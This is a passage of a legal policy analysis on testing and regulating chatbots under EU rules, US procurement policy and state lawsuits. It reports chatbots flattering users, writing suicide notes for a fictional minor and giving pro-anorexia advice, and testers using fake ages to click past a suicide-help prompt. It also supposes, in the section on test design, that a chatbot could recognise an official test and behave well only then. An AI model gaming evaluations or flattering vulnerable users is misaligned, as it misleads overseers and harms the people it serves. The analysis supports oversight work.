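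The EU AI Act's phrase "objective, or the effect" is more useful to regulators than Washington's "designed to", because an authority can rely on what the system did to people instead of looking for evidence of what the company planned. The act's preamble states that the company need not have intended the harm. But the technique must still be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, which leaves room to argue over whether the ban covers a model that learned such behavior in training.

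The European Commission published guidelines on the AI Act's prohibited practices in February 2025. According to LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act*, they offer legal explanations and practical examples, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. heise's *AI Act in practice* describes the guidelines as non-binding and Article 5 as leaving a great deal of room for interpretation. Under the guidelines, authorities assessing harm should consider factors such as how severe it is, how long it lasts and how vulnerable the affected people are. These factors are sensible, but they don't amount to a test protocol.

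No authority appears to have published a decision that applies the manipulation clause to a chatbot. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion app, €5 million in 2025, but it did so under privacy law, for failings such as the lack of age checks. The regulator could prove these failings without showing that the chatbot had manipulated anyone.

### The EU's nudification ban

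The EU's newer ban is much closer to something a tester could use. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 5 to prohibit AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. The regulation entered into force on July 27, and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on December 2.

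A company breaks the rule if it puts a system on the market whose purpose is to make such images, such as an app that advertises undressing people. It also breaks the rule if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them and to correct misuse. This second condition covers general image generators with weak filters.

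This avoids the strict liability that is the main problem with Minnesota's ban. A filter that missed one request in a million would probably satisfy the EU rule, since nobody could easily reproduce the failure. The text also deals with most of xAI's complaints about Minnesota:

| | Minnesota | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Makes no difference | Explicit consent makes the image lawful |
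| Body parts | Include the inner thigh and groin | Genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, exposed female breasts |
| Virtual swimwear try-on | Probably a violation | Lawful if intimate parts stay covered or the person consents |
| Company's precautions | No defense | Central to whether a general-purpose tool is lawful |

The European Union's regulation gives satire only limited protection. Its preamble excludes cartoonish and physically impossible bodies, but not realistic depictions of people in unrealistic settings. A realistic picture of two governors as sumo wrestlers could therefore still be covered by the regulation if it showed them from behind.

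A tester would have to decide what "reproducible" means. It could be one success in ten attempts or one in 10,000, using plain requests or the tricks that users share online. The preamble helps somewhat by describing adequate safeguards as those that match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, including when users get around them in foreseeable ways. The word "demonstrably" comes close to requiring a test, but "sufficiently" sets no threshold for passing it. An unchanged filter could also become inadequate as the state of the art improves.

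The regulation makes testing easier in one respect. Someone who tests whether a system will generate child sexual abuse material risks committing a crime if it does, but the preamble treats legitimate testing of compliance with the ban as an activity that national law can exempt. For images of adults, a tester can upload her own photo. Her consent makes the resulting image lawful, but if the system never asked about consent, it would probably do the same with a stranger's photo.

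Regulators haven't settled these details yet. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so companies had to comply before the final guidance existed. A day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. Even a well-drafted definition needs enforcement, though one day is too short to judge how well this ban is being enforced.

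National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A case about Grok would probably go to the EU's AI Office instead, because the preamble gives that office exclusive responsibility for most systems whose maker also built the underlying model. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is *lower* (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million could therefore owe at most €70,000, which may not be enough to deter it.

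The ban on using such systems also has a gap, because it applies only to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of that term excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate at home is therefore left to national criminal law.

The preamble also defends the ban as a justified limit on free expression, because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people, exempts images made with consent and requires only reasonable safeguards for general-purpose tools. An American court wouldn't accept a legislature's defense of its own law as proof that the law is justified. But xAI could cite the EU rule in its Minnesota case as an example of a less restrictive law that targets the same harm.

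### The US government as a buyer

The US government has no general standard for AI outputs, but it has one for the language models it buys. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" requires them not to manipulate their answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

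The second principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asked for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the model's hidden instructions, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, so a model with a slant can comply if the vendor is open about it. Because the rule depends on the developer's intent, a biased answer is evidence of a violation but not proof.

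In a December 2025 memo, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. If they need more detail, they can ask about training, hidden instructions and the results of bias evaluations. The memo doesn't specify which evaluation to use or what score is good enough. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and, under the order, owe the cost of decommissioning its system.

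An agency could use tests that already exist. In November 2025, Anthropic published one with 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing political positions, such as essays for and against a health policy. A grader compares the two replies for depth and willingness to help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides evenly in 94% of pairs and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the main grader, so an agency would want someone else to repeat it. But the method is better than asking whether a single answer is "woke", because the grader doesn't need to know where the political center is.

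If Congress required every private chatbot to avoid favoring DEI, the law would single out a viewpoint and would almost certainly fail in court. The order distinguishes buying AI from regulating it, and says the government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private market. The government has more freedom as a buyer because it is choosing a tool for its own work. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning services on the condition that the funded projects didn't counsel patients about abortion.

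The First Amendment limits that freedom. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it controlled what they said outside the funded program. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), it held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for criticism. An agency can therefore probably require neutral answers from the chatbot on its own website, but not from the version the vendor sells to everyone else. The vendor may still change both versions because maintaining one model is cheaper.

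States could use the same freedom for more modest purposes. A school district buying a homework chatbot could require that it respond to no more than one in 1,000 goodbyes by pleading with the student to stay, and the district probably wouldn't have to satisfy strict scrutiny. This would produce a working test and some evidence about whether vendors can pass it, though it wouldn't help a child who talks to a companion app at home.

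### What American states could copy from China

Many of China's banned categories would be unconstitutional in an American statute. The First Amendment protects insults to the nation's image, including flag burning, and calls for revolution unless they are intended and likely to incite imminent lawless action. It also protects discriminatory opinions and many false statements. American law already restricts obscenity, defamation, copyright infringement and some uses of a person's likeness, each with its own definitions and defenses. A state would have to build its question bank from those narrower rules.

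A state could apply China's testing method to other risks, such as chatbots that plead with users who say goodbye or generate fake nudes. It could adopt the minimum number of questions per risk, the random draws, the use of both human and software graders, and the regular updates. It should set a separate pass mark for each risk, so that a chatbot that sends sexual messages to children can't pass because of a high score on copyright. Someone other than the company should write the questions, keep them private and check the graders.

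The most valuable part to copy is probably the pairing of questions a model must refuse with questions it must answer. For Washington's clause on goodbyes, one set of conversations could have a child say goodnight. The other could call for a warm or even insistent reply, such as when a child is sad about leaving summer camp or says "goodbye forever" in a way that suggests she is in danger. A chatbot that turned cold whenever anyone said goodbye would do well on the first set and badly on the second.

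But an American state couldn't simply copy the 5% limit on refusals. If AI outputs are protected speech, a law that forces a company's chatbot to answer raises the separate problem of compelled speech. The state could still measure wrongful refusals, publish the results, and relax its own ban if the ban was blocking too many harmless replies.

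## What legal role a test result can play

Suppose an investigator says goodbye to a companion chatbot 10,000 times from accounts that look like a minor's, and 30 of the replies are pleas to stay. Under Washington's law, that result is evidence about whether the operator's measures were reasonable. It is not conclusive, and the operator can respond with its own evidence.

A legislature could give the result more force by defining a violation as exceeding a limit in a specified test, protecting operators that pass, forbidding the release of a chatbot that hasn't passed, or just requiring operators to run the test and publish the results. No American companion chatbot law appears to set a pass mark yet, so states that sue have to rely on other evidence.

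### How states prove a violation now

On January 8, Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses Character.AI's maker and its two founders of exposing children to sexual conversations and encouraging suicide. Its main claim is that the company broke the state's consumer protection law through unfair and deceptive practices, and it doesn't rely on a behavioral ban.

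Many of the chat logs in the complaint come from private lawsuits, including Megan Garcia's, and the test conversations come from journalists. One reporter opened an account that gave her age as 16, and a "pro-anorexia" character told her to eat 900 to 1,200 calories a day. After the company announced new protections for minors, researchers working with *60 Minutes* logged in with a fake age and clicked past a suicide-help message to keep chatting.

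The company's own documents may be the strongest evidence, but the public can't read them. Kentucky obtained them under a confidentiality agreement, so the public version of the complaint has blanks where it describes several of the worst conversations.

This evidence can show that harmful replies occurred, and perhaps that the company knew about them, but not how often they occurred. A deception claim may not need a rate. Character.AI said on its website that its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users", and a few transcripts of harmful replies help to show that this was misleading. The company can answer that "should" expresses a goal and not a guarantee. A more cautious company could avoid a deception claim by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer.

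Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) uses more research than Kentucky's, though some of it proves less than it seems to:

| Evidence in Florida's complaint | What it helps to prove | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers posed as teenagers, and ChatGPT wrote suicide notes for a fictional 13-year-old | The safeguards failed | No rate in ordinary use |
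| A former OpenAI researcher scored one man's chats and found that ChatGPT agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91% | What happened to that man | People noticed this log because it went so badly |
| In 47,000 conversations, ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no" | A tendency to agree | "Yes" is often the right answer |
| Chatbots backed a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her room for a month 90% of the time | A problem with chatbots generally | The figure pools several chatbots, so it gives no rate for ChatGPT |

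The complaint also lists offering a product "without adequate safety testing" as an unfair practice. It alleges that OpenAI compressed months of testing for its GPT-4o model into one week so it could launch a day before Google. If a court accepts this theory, a company could be liable for failing to test even though no statute specified which tests to run. "Adequate" would then raise the same difficulty as "reasonable measures".

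Chat logs can be used in court. Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026) reports that Delaware's Court of Chancery admitted excerpts of a chatbot conversation in an acquisition dispute and quoted the chatbot's output in its opinion. The law firm also notes that California bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", so an operator there will struggle to defend a harmful reply by saying the model generated the words at random.

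An expert has to explain the results of a large test, and the judge can exclude that testimony. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), which many states follow, judges consider a method's known or potential error rate, among other things. A judge could therefore exclude a regulator's best evidence before a jury hears it if the regulator never checked its AI grader against human graders.

In three private suits over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts agree, the families will lose their defect claims. Test results are probably most useful for those claims, because a defect claim is about how the system behaves in general. A state could still sue over what the company told the public.

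### The letter from 42 attorneys general

Many attorneys general asked for testing before they sued anyone. In a letter dated December 9, 2025, 42 of them warned more than a dozen technology companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Signatories included Florida's James Uthmeier, who sued OpenAI six months later. (Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* lists him under Ohio by mistake.)

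In their letter, the state attorneys general ask companies to test models before release, recall products if they can't stem the dangerous outputs, and allow outside audits that state and federal regulators can review, according to PYMNTS. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) adds that they want named executives to be responsible and call for "reasonable and appropriate" safety tests. That wording lets companies choose the tests. The stated purpose of the tests is to ensure that models do not produce potentially harmful outputs of this kind, but no finite number of conversations can establish that.

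The letter may matter in court even though it isn't law. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* describes its warning that some outputs could be crimes, since many states punish people who encourage others to use drugs or commit violence. A company that received the letter and did nothing will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about the risk.

### Attorneys general and private plaintiffs

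An attorney general can demand a company's documents before filing a suit. *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill, 2026) describes the usual tools, subpoenas and civil investigative demands. It also reports that the Federal Trade Commission ordered five companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to explain how they test for negative effects after deployment. A family usually has to sue and survive a motion to dismiss before it sees such records, although it may already have the most important chat log on the child's phone.

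A violation rate is more useful to the state than to a family. If a chatbot pleads with users to stay after 0.3% of goodbyes, the attorney general can use the rate to show a pattern that justifies penalties or a court order. A parent has to show that her own child received a plea, and the rate doesn't make that likely.

Oregon lets injured users recover $1,000 per violation if their actual losses are smaller. That is too little to pay for a difficult lawsuit about one chatbot's tone. But if 10,000 children could sue together, the claim would be worth at least $10 million, and a company might settle even if it had a good defense. A court might not allow a joint suit, because the transcripts differ from child to child, and so does the evidence that the operator had reason to believe the child was a minor.

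Private suits can proceed even when an attorney general is busy or friendly with the industry. But an attorney general can decide that a message like "I'll miss you!" isn't worth a lawsuit, while a lawyer who earns a share of $1,000 per violation has less reason to hold back. It would make sense to let families sue over the clearest violations, such as sexual messages to a known child, and leave vaguer clauses, such as the one on "excessive praise", to public officials.

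A lawsuit can also give a test legal force without new legislation. Kentucky is seeking an injunction, and under state law each breach of one carries a penalty of up to $25,000, compared with $2,000 for a willful violation of the consumer protection law itself. A settlement could set a limit on pleas and require an outside tester to run 10,000 goodbyes every quarter. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), by lawyers at O'Melveny, predicts that other states will adapt Kentucky's legal theories. Those states could also copy the terms of a good settlement.

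### Four ways to give a test legal force

| Role of the test | Who has to prove what | How a company could game it | Main constitutional problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines the violation | The state proves that the result exceeded the limit | Train the chatbot to recognize the test | The limit still restricts speech, and a private body may have set it |
| Creates a safe harbor or presumption | The operator proves that it passed | Choose the easiest test or auditor | Speakers may have to prove their innocence |
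| Is a condition of release | The operator proves that it passed before anyone can use the chatbot | Certify one version and release another | Prior restraint |
| Must be run and published | The state proves that the report is missing or false | Claim that the law doesn't apply, or pick a flattering measure | Compelled speech |

**The test defines the violation.** This is the simplest rule to enforce, because nobody has to argue about what "manipulative" means after the test is written. It also gives companies the strongest reason to cheat. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized an official emissions test and reduced emissions only while it ran. Researchers exposed this by measuring emissions on real roads. A chatbot could likewise learn to recognize a test and behave better during it, without anyone at the company intending it, so the law should let regulators use real conversations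 as well as the official test.

A state may want an industry group or standards body to write the test, because these groups have more technical staff than most legislatures. Relying on a private standard is risky when the standard restricts speech. In *Engdahl v. City of Kenosha* (1970), a federal court blocked an ordinance that used the film industry's own ratings to decide which movies minors could see. Courts may also object if the law gives companies power over their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers help set wages and hours for the rest. A legislature can reduce both risks by adopting one dated version of a private test and having a public agency approve every change.

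**Passing protects the operator.** A full safe harbor ends the case once the operator proves that its chatbot passed the test. A presumption that the operator's measures were reasonable is weaker, since the state can still win by showing that they were unreasonable despite the pass. Operators would prefer the safe harbor, but a presumption works much better against a chatbot that behaves well only during tests.

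Either version becomes harder to defend if the underlying ban is too broad. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Court rejected a California rule that made people claiming a tax exemption prove that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. If a ban on flattery covers ordinary encouragement, and an operator can escape liability only by paying for a test, a challenger can argue that the state is making speakers pay to avoid liability for that encouragement. The state should therefore write a ban that could survive a legal challenge without the safe harbor.

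**Passing is a condition of release.** This is the only rule that protects children before they encounter a harmful reply. It may also be a prior restraint, meaning that the government stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof and to get a prompt decision from a judge. A release condition normally puts the burden of proof on the chatbot's maker, who must show that the chatbot passed before releasing it.

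A state can reply that testing a chatbot is more like checking a car's brakes than reviewing a film. That seems fair for a test of whether an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, which is unprotected speech. It is less convincing for a test of flattery, where graders have to judge the words. Blocking a chatbot that failed would also block harmless uses, such as help with algebra. The state could reduce this problem by blocking only the risky features, such as romantic role-play or long-term memory on minors' accounts, until the chatbot passes.

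Florida has asked for a much broader order, a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. Uthmeier requested it on September 28, according to Stan (2026) in *Stop calling it safe*. Two weeks earlier, Dickerson (2026) had reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge had returned the case to the Florida courts.

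The request would apply during development, before a model has produced any output for users to read. This may help Florida argue that it isn't restricting speech, but a judge would have little evidence about the models to be blocked. The phrase "independent guardrails" also doesn't define what a model must do to pass. Florida also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance, so OpenAI could cite *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down scandalous newspapers as nuisances.

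**The operator must test and publish.** This rule doesn't restrict what a chatbot says, so it is the easiest to reconcile with the chatbot's speech rights, if any. But it does compel the company to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. A company might object similarly to publishing its opinion of how manipulative its chatbot is. A count, such as 30 pleas to stay in 10,000 scripted goodbyes, looks more like the factual disclosures that courts often allow.

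### What happened when New York City required a test

New York City has tried the mildest of these rules in Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use the software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.6 and keep using the tool. But the employer may not want to, because a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a discrimination suit.

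In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit results. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 4.6%) and the required notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override human judgment. An employer can decide that its tool is just one factor among several and post nothing. Outsiders can't see how the employer makes its decisions, so they can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

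The New York State Comptroller's office audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and provided some of the missing evidence. The city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency depended mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the right agency.

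The auditors didn't prove the 17 potential violations, but the audit makes an innocent explanation of the 18 reports less plausible. It also shows that waiting for complaints doesn't work, because an applicant who never hears back doesn't know that software ranked her 400th.

A testing law for chatbots should do somewhat better, because anyone can open the app and see that the chatbot exists. Operators could still dispute whether theirs is a "companion" chatbot, especially under Oregon's narrow definition. A state could require every operator of a chatbot with at least a certain number of users to file either a test result or a signed explanation of why the law doesn't apply. Failing to file would then be a violation that an official could find without waiting for a complaint.

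### Who may run the test

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law applies to developers of the most advanced models, so it will not cover many small companion apps.

A formally independent auditor can still want the company to hire it again. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely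 that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut pollution. Auditors have the same incentive when chatbot companies choose and pay them, and a state could copy all three changes.

Independent researchers can find problems that an official auditor wasn't looking for. The attorneys general asked companies to let academic and civil society groups evaluate models before release without retaliation, as Storyboard18 reports, and publish without the company's approval. Protection from retaliation matters because many companies' terms of service forbid the deception that testing requires, such as lying about one's age. A federal court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that researchers who make fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination don't commit a federal computer crime just by breaking the sites' terms. The company can still end the study by closing their accounts.

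A statute could protect researchers who use test accounts, avoid real users' data and report serious flaws to the company first. It should also let them publish their findings, because otherwise a company could welcome outside testing and keep every embarrassing result secret.

Some tests, such as checking whether an image generator will make child sexual abuse material, can be illegal without special permission. In November 2025, the British government changed its Crime and Policing Bill to let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations to test models for this material under set conditions. This is a sensible way to get evidence that nobody else can lawfully collect, though it leaves out researchers the government doesn't choose. American states can't fully copy it, because a state's permission doesn't protect a tester from federal prosecution.

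### Should a pass protect the company?

The case for a safe harbor is strongest where a ban is hard to apply. An operator that doesn't know how a jury will interpret "emotional dependence" has good reason to make its chatbot cold to every child. With a published limit on pleas to stay, it could keep a friendly goodbye such as "Sleep well, I enjoyed this!" A safe harbor also gives a small company a definite test to pass, whereas "reasonable measures" may mean whatever its richest competitor does.

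The objection to granting immunity for passing a test is that a weak test would protect a harmful product. If an American state attached immunity to a single overall pass mark like China's, a family whose child received hundreds of sexual messages could lose its lawsuit because the chatbot scored well on unrelated risks. Companies would also lobby for easy tests, and immunity would give them a stronger reason to do so.

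Medical device law offers a useful comparison. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that had gone through a federal review averaging about 20 hours. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked most claims over a heart catheter that had passed the full review, which averaged 1,200 hours. The Court was interpreting a federal statute, not designing a safe harbor, but the result makes sense as policy because a company should get more protection from passing a harder test.

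No existing test of companion chatbots resembles the 1,200-hour review, so a presumption seems better than immunity for now. A drafter could write:

> An operator that passes the agency's current test is presumed to have taken reasonable measures against the outputs tested. The presumption ends when the operator substantially changes the chatbot, or when it knows that violations in actual use exceed the test's limit.

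This protects an operator only for what the test measured, so a good score on goodbyes wouldn't excuse sexual messages. The last condition deals with chatbots that behave better when they recognize a test. Under that condition, however, an operator could keep its presumption by not looking at real conversations, so the state would also have to require regular sampling of them.

### Federal efforts to displace state laws

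Congress could make much of this unnecessary by overriding the state laws. President Trump's December 2025 executive order called for a single national standard and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but it made an exception for child safety, as Alston & Bird notes. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, though the department did help stop Colorado's discrimination law, which the state replaced with a narrower one in May. The Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, according to a June commentary from WLF, a legal foundation. For three years, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would override state rules on developing models but leave rules on offering and using them in place. That version would probably leave Washington State's ban on manipulative goodbyes in force but override a state rule against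 developing untested models.
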